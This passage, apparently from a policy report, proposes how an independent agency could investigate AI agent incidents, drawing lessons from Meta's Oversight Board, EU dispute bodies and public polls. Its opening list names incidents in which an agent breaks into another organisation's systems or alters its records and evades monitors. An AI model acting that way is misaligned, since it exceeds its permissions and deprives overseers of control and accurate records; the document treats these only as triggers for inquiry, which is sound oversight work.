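- an agent has entered another organisation's systems without permission;
- an agent has altered its own records or evaded the people monitoring it, outside a test designed to provoke this;
- the developer has seen the same behaviour before and its fix has failed.

Among tens of thousands of incidents, many may meet the third condition only trivially, so the agency would need to settle some with a day's work and keep full inquiries for the worst. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* suggested a similar arrangement, in which companies could volunteer for an inquiry but the law would compel one if the incident was above a set severity.

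The developer should not make the final decision on whether an incident meets the conditions, because it could keep investigators away by changing a single adjective in its report. A regulator would be a better judge, but it might prefer not to open a case that reflected badly on its own rules. Political appointees might avoid a case that embarrassed the government, as the Cyber Safety Review Board may have done when it passed over SolarWinds. The permanent staff of an independent agency are the most trustworthy choice, working from published conditions and giving written reasons whenever they decline a case. Victims and employees should be able to ask them to reconsider.

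To catch inaccurate reports, the staff would also need to check a random sample of the incidents that developers had dismissed. If they read 300 and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the dismissals were wrong. But 1% of 20,000 dismissed incidents is 200, and the worst incident of the year could be among them. Sampling would reveal a habitually careless developer, but the agency would still need a victim or an employee to come forward about a single grave incident that a developer had hidden.

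Until such an agency exists, evaluators who already work inside a developer could apply the rule. METR's team at Anthropic could start within hours and would know where the company keeps its records. Apollo Research wants that kind of access partly because many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every system, and nobody can judge those from the finished model. But these evaluators are there by invitation, and they could lose their access if they called for a public inquiry into their host. Written conditions would help them, since an evaluator required to report every break-in to another company's systems would have no discretion over whether to report one.

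## Whose findings are believed: evidence from content-moderation appeals and polls

An investigator can be skilled, quick and free of conflicts of interest, and still convince nobody. Trust is people's willingness to believe a finding, while trustworthiness is how far the finding deserves belief. Either can exist without the other. Families of the Jeju Air victims rejected evidence about the pilots that may have been sound, while news sites repeated a false story that an AI agent had wiped a season of Swedish television. Letting a second team re-check a finding can make it more trustworthy, but this won't persuade people who distrust that team as well.

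Outside bodies have reviewed social media companies' decisions for several years. Meta set up its own Oversight Board to hear complaints about its decisions on users' posts, and the EU has created a system of independent dispute bodies. The records of these bodies show how often companies hand over evidence and accept results they dislike.

### How Meta funds and staffs its Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, decides whether Meta was right to remove or leave up a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads. Its members include academics, journalists and former politicians.

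Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust. Under the Board's bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), Meta can't take back money it has put into the trust, so members who rule against the company don't endanger the existing funds. But the money runs out, and Meta decides whether to add more. It put in $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* records a further $30 million to keep the Board running through 2027, along with budget cuts. In May 2026 Meta extended the funding through 2028. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, wrote that the company had not disclosed the amount, though MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* put it at $13 million, citing Reuters. These payments cover different periods, so they don't prove that Meta is putting financial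 pressure on the Board. But the Board has a reason to keep Meta content, because it needs a new grant every year or two and Meta is its only funder.

Meta also selects the trustees, who formally appoint the Board's members, but only from candidates that a majority of existing members have approved. Members serve three-year terms, for up to nine years. The trustees can remove a member early only for breaking the code of conduct, never for a ruling on a post. METR's researchers had no comparable protection against losing future invitations from AI developers.

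The Board is also freer to publish than METR's team was at OpenAI. Meta gets about three days to check some decisions for private information, but it can't otherwise change them.

### 65 decisions from 558,235 appeals

A user must go through Meta's appeals process before turning to the Oversight Board. A committee of Board members then picks cases, using criteria such as importance and value as precedents, and the full Board can overrule its choices. Five members, including at least one from the region concerned, decide each standard case, and the whole Board reviews their draft decision. The committee has up to 90 days to choose a case, and the Board aims to rule within 90 days of announcing it, so a standard appeal can take six months. The limit for urgent cases is 30 days.

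In 2024 Meta's Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. It can't give most users a remedy, so its usefulness depends on Meta applying each ruling to similar posts. Meta promises to look for identical posts in a similar context, but acts on them only if it decides it has the technical and operational capacity.

The Oversight Board overturned Meta in 14 of the 20 cases it decided in 2021. Its report for 2024 gave no overall rate, but 31 of that year's 65 decisions were summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta has already admitted a mistake and reversed itself. According to *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, Meta does this after the Board has selected the case. Nearly half the 2024 decisions therefore concerned errors that Meta recognised once it knew outsiders were reviewing the case.

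This is a benefit of outside review, and AI developers might similarly reconsider incidents they had dismissed if an agency could pick any of them for inspection. But the Board's overturn rate can't show how often Meta is wrong overall, because users appeal decisions they think are mistaken and the committee then selects the difficult or important ones.

### Binding rulings and optional advice

Meta must carry out an Oversight Board ruling on a post within seven days unless doing so could break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly within 60 days but need not adopt them.

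By August 2025 the Board had made 317 recommendations. It reports that 74% of them were complete, in progress or, according to Meta, things the company already did. The share that Meta has proved it carried out is much smaller. Published evidence showed that it had carried out 60 recommendations in full (19%) and another 47 in part (15%). Meta had reported progress on 89 more, and said that a further 47 were done or already routine but published no proof. It had declined, omitted or reframed 72. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure, 80%, which includes recommendations that the company has only agreed to explore.

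Some of the changes were substantial. For example, Meta began labelling AI-generated content and stopped automatically removing posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", about people it had designated as dangerous. After the second change, the Board's staff found 19.5% more daily posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views. They compared the months before and after, so other events may explain part of the increase, but they did not have to rely on Meta to measure it.

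In January 2025 Meta changed several rules without first asking the Board for an advisory opinion. It announced the end of its American fact-checking programme in favour of Community Notes, in which users add context to posts. It also loosened its rules on hateful speech and cut back automated enforcement. The Board at first welcomed the plan to rethink fact-checking, but in April it criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and for publishing nothing about any assessment of their effect on human rights. The Board could still rule on individual posts, but it could not restore the old rules.

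Meta consulted the Oversight Board before taking Community Notes abroad. The Board advised caution in countries with repressive governments, large disinformation networks or high-risk elections. In September 2026, after Meta announced tests in 16 Latin American countries, the Board said some of those countries had such problems (Oversight Board, 2026). It was still waiting for the first report it had requested on how Meta would judge the risks. It credited Meta with following its advice to run tests before a full launch, so the consultation had some effect even though the Board had no veto.

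An AI company could treat an investigator the same way. It might accept and even publish a finding about one incident but ignore a recommendation to change how it trains its models, even though the recommendation would matter more for preventing the next incident.

### What Meta did not tell the Board

The Board depends on Meta for most of its evidence. Meta must supply the post, its history and the reasons for the decision. But even though it is the company under review, Meta can refuse further requests if it decides that the Board does not reasonably need the information, or for legal, privacy, safety or technical reasons.

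In 2021 the Oversight Board asked Facebook (now Meta) 46 questions about its suspension of Donald Trump. Facebook declined to answer seven and answered two only in part. It also said that cross-check, a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review, applied to a small number of decisions. The Board published its ruling on Trump in May without knowing the size of the system. That September the *Wall Street Journal*, using leaked documents, reported that cross-check covered millions of users. The Board then said that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming.

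Job security and the right to publish could not make up for the information members were missing. They didn't find the omission themselves and might never have known about it without the leak. An AI investigator with no legal power to search a developer's records faces the same risk.

### The EU's dispute bodies

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, lets users take a complaint to an out-of-court dispute body certified by a national regulator for up to five years. The body must have the necessary expertise and be independent of both platforms and users, and what it pays the people who decide disputes must not depend on the outcome. It should normally decide within 90 days.

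The user chooses the dispute body and pays little or nothing, while the platform pays the body's fees even if the platform wins. A dispute body could therefore attract more complaints, and so more fees, by siding with users. Gujarat's pollution auditors had the opposite incentive, to favour the factories, because the factories chose them. Certification guards against dispute bodies favouring users to some extent, but a platform that loses repeatedly can still accuse the body of siding with its customers.

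Platforms can ignore the decisions because the DSA gives these bodies no power to impose a settlement. Platforms must engage with the bodies in good faith, but that duty is vague. If a platform doesn't carry out a decision in a user's favor, the user can still go to court. Platforms must also publish the share of decisions they carry out, so regulators can compare those figures with the bodies' own.

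*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares the first reports from five of the nine certified bodies. Eder and Russo work for one of them, User Rights in Berlin, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software and advice. Both employers would benefit if platforms took the system more seriously. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it completed. It measures compliance as the share of cases in which the platform ended up treating the post as User Rights thought it should, which was almost 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta's platforms.

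Meta has promised to obey the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but it seldom follows the decisions of a body that users chose and that the law requires it to pay. A company may find it easier to obey a few dozen rulings a year than thousands, and it may doubt the quality of decisions by bodies it had no part in creating. But TikTok has complied with most of these bodies' decisions, so a large platform can do so if it wants to.

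### Winning because the platform sent nothing

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the fullest figures, covering April 2025 to March 2026. The centre, another certified body, received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average. In 7,378 of them (72%), it ruled for the user by default because the platform had not sent the disputed content. It saw the content in the other 2,907 and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of those.

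Users won 88% of the time when default rulings are counted, but most of these wins show only that the platform failed to cooperate. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often platforms make the wrong decision. Appeals Centre Europe's first report, *Transparency Report* (2025), had the same problem. Its headline figure was that more than three-quarters of over 1,500 decisions had gone against the platform. Such figures can win a review body public support without showing that its judgments are sound.

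The centre saw the content far more often in some kinds of dispute than in others.

| What the user disputed | How often the centre saw the content | Platform overturned after review |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful post left online | About 2,100 of 3,200 decisions (66%) | 63% |
| Removal of the user's post | Nearly 600 of 1,800 decisions (33%) | 52% |
| Suspension of the user's account | Fewer than 150 of over 5,000 eligible disputes (under 3%) | 35% |

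When a platform leaves a post online, the centre can view it through the user's link without the platform's help. After a removal or suspension, the company usually holds the evidence. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. The centre says that platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide it, and that some claim they can't find the post.

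A default win often doesn't help the user. The centre says it hears every week from frustrated people whose accounts remain suspended. Even a full review may change nothing. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on complaints from three groups that campaign against hate speech, but knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. In another case, it ruled against TikTok over a video in which someone had used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about the war in Ukraine. The video was still online in mid-April.

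The centre began with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust, which Meta funded, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. The grant does not seem to have made the centre lenient towards Meta. In the cases it reviewed about harmful posts left online, it overturned the decisions of Meta's Instagram and Facebook 71% and 55% of the time, compared with 63% for TikTok and 53% for YouTube. The cases may differ too much for a fair comparison between companies.

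### Does outside review make people trust a decision?

Appeals to the Oversight Board rose by 33% in 2024, and the Appeals Centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. This growth is weak evidence of trust, because someone who has lost an account may try every available route without expecting much from any of them. Campaigning organisations also submitted many of the centre's cases.

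Experiments provide better evidence, though they tested simplified versions of these systems. Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios published a large online experiment in 2020 in which people contested an unfavourable decision by a moderation algorithm. None of the several kinds of appeal they tested made people see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal at all. In their appeals, many participants objected to automation or to the moderation system as a whole, which a second review of one post could not address.

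In 2022 Christina Pan and colleagues showed American Facebook users a series of moderation decisions, each attributed at random to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants considered the expert panels more legitimate than the algorithms or juries. But how legitimate they found a decision depended more on whether they agreed with it than on who had supposedly made it.

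If the same is true of AI incidents, even an ideal investigator will struggle to persuade people who dislike the result. Someone who fears AI may dismiss a finding of human error, and a developer's admirers may dismiss a finding of recklessness. The advantage of expert panels is still encouraging, because an agency can choose who investigates but should not choose its findings to please the public. However, nobody in either experiment had lost money or a relative, and the Jeju Air families show that people who have may be much less patient.

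### What the polls say about AI overseers

Americans strongly support independent oversight of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 86% would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. It also found that 24% had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had little or none. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before release. In the same survey, 43% thought regulations drafted by the industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

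People agree less about who should oversee AI than about the need for oversight. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to AI development but were divided over who should regulate it (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* asked 2,000 adults about six kinds of organisation that might manage powerful AI, because support for oversight in general does not show whom people would trust to do it.

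The nonprofit Fathom has repeatedly asked whom people trust to govern AI. Fathom (2025) found that 56% of Americans trusted independent experts, 50% trusted technology companies and 35% trusted the federal government. Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025) reported 42% for federal agencies from a Fathom survey. Fathom's *AI Governance* reported a later poll in which 71% trusted independent experts, 61% technology companies, 51% federal agencies and 37% elected officials.

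Fathom promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assessors that new laws in California and Connecticut allow those states to approve, so it has an interest in finding public support for them. Kalkar and colleagues cite its finding that 67% of Americans have a positive impression of IVOs and 70% consider them an important first step. Few respondents can have known much about IVOs beforehand, so their answers probably depended heavily on how the pollster described them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* calls an IVO an "independent, expert-led organization", a description that would encourage favourable answers. A fairer poll would also state who pays the IVO and whether it can compel a company to hand over records.

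Wording may also explain why half of Americans trusted technology companies in Fathom's 2025 poll while only a quarter trusted the leaders of AI companies in Quinnipiac's. People may trust a company whose products they use but distrust its chief executive. Quinnipiac also asked its question after weeks of news about rogue agents. Neither figure shows how many people would believe a particular company's report on its own incident.

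The polls also list "independent experts" and "federal agencies" as separate options, although an accident board is both. People might trust an AI agency run by specialists with fixed terms as they trust independent experts, or they might distrust it as part of the federal government. To find out, researchers could adapt Pan's method by showing people the same incident report and evidence and varying whether the report came from the developer, a nonprofit, an IVO or a public agency. They should include some findings that clear the developer, because a body that people believe only when it blames a company would be of limited use.

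### Judging a post and finding a cause

Reviewing a post is easier than investigating an AI incident. The post is usually short and doesn't change, and the reviewer compares it with a written rule and chooses between a few outcomes. Two reviewers may disagree about whether a joke is hateful, but they can read the same joke. An incident investigator has to reconstruct events from records that may be incomplete or false, then work out what would have happened if the training or safeguards had been different. Even for single posts, the Appeals Centre took 65 days on average, though much of that time can be spent waiting for the platform.

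The Oversight Board finds it harder to explain failures than to judge posts. In October 2026 it criticised Meta for wrongly removing the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, shortly before the midterm elections, and for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election (Oversight Board, 2026). The Board could tell that both actions were mistakes, but it said it "remains unclear" why Meta had not fixed the No Kings error sooner or given the movement's accounts the extra protection of cross-check. To answer that, someone would have to examine Meta's internal alerts and question its staff, as an accident investigator would.

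After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board also asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election safeguards worked. Meta still publishes counts of its activity, such as the number of accounts removed, but not how often it makes mistakes. A developer could likewise report how many agents it had stopped without revealing how many it had missed.

Default rulings would also work differently for AI. When a platform sends no evidence, a dispute body can reasonably rule that the user's post should be restored. But an agency can't conclude that a flaw in training caused an incident just because the developer withheld its logs. It could instead presume that the incident was serious and restrict the model until the developer produced them. This would give the developer a strong reason to cooperate, but until it did, nobody outside the company would know why the agent had misbehaved.
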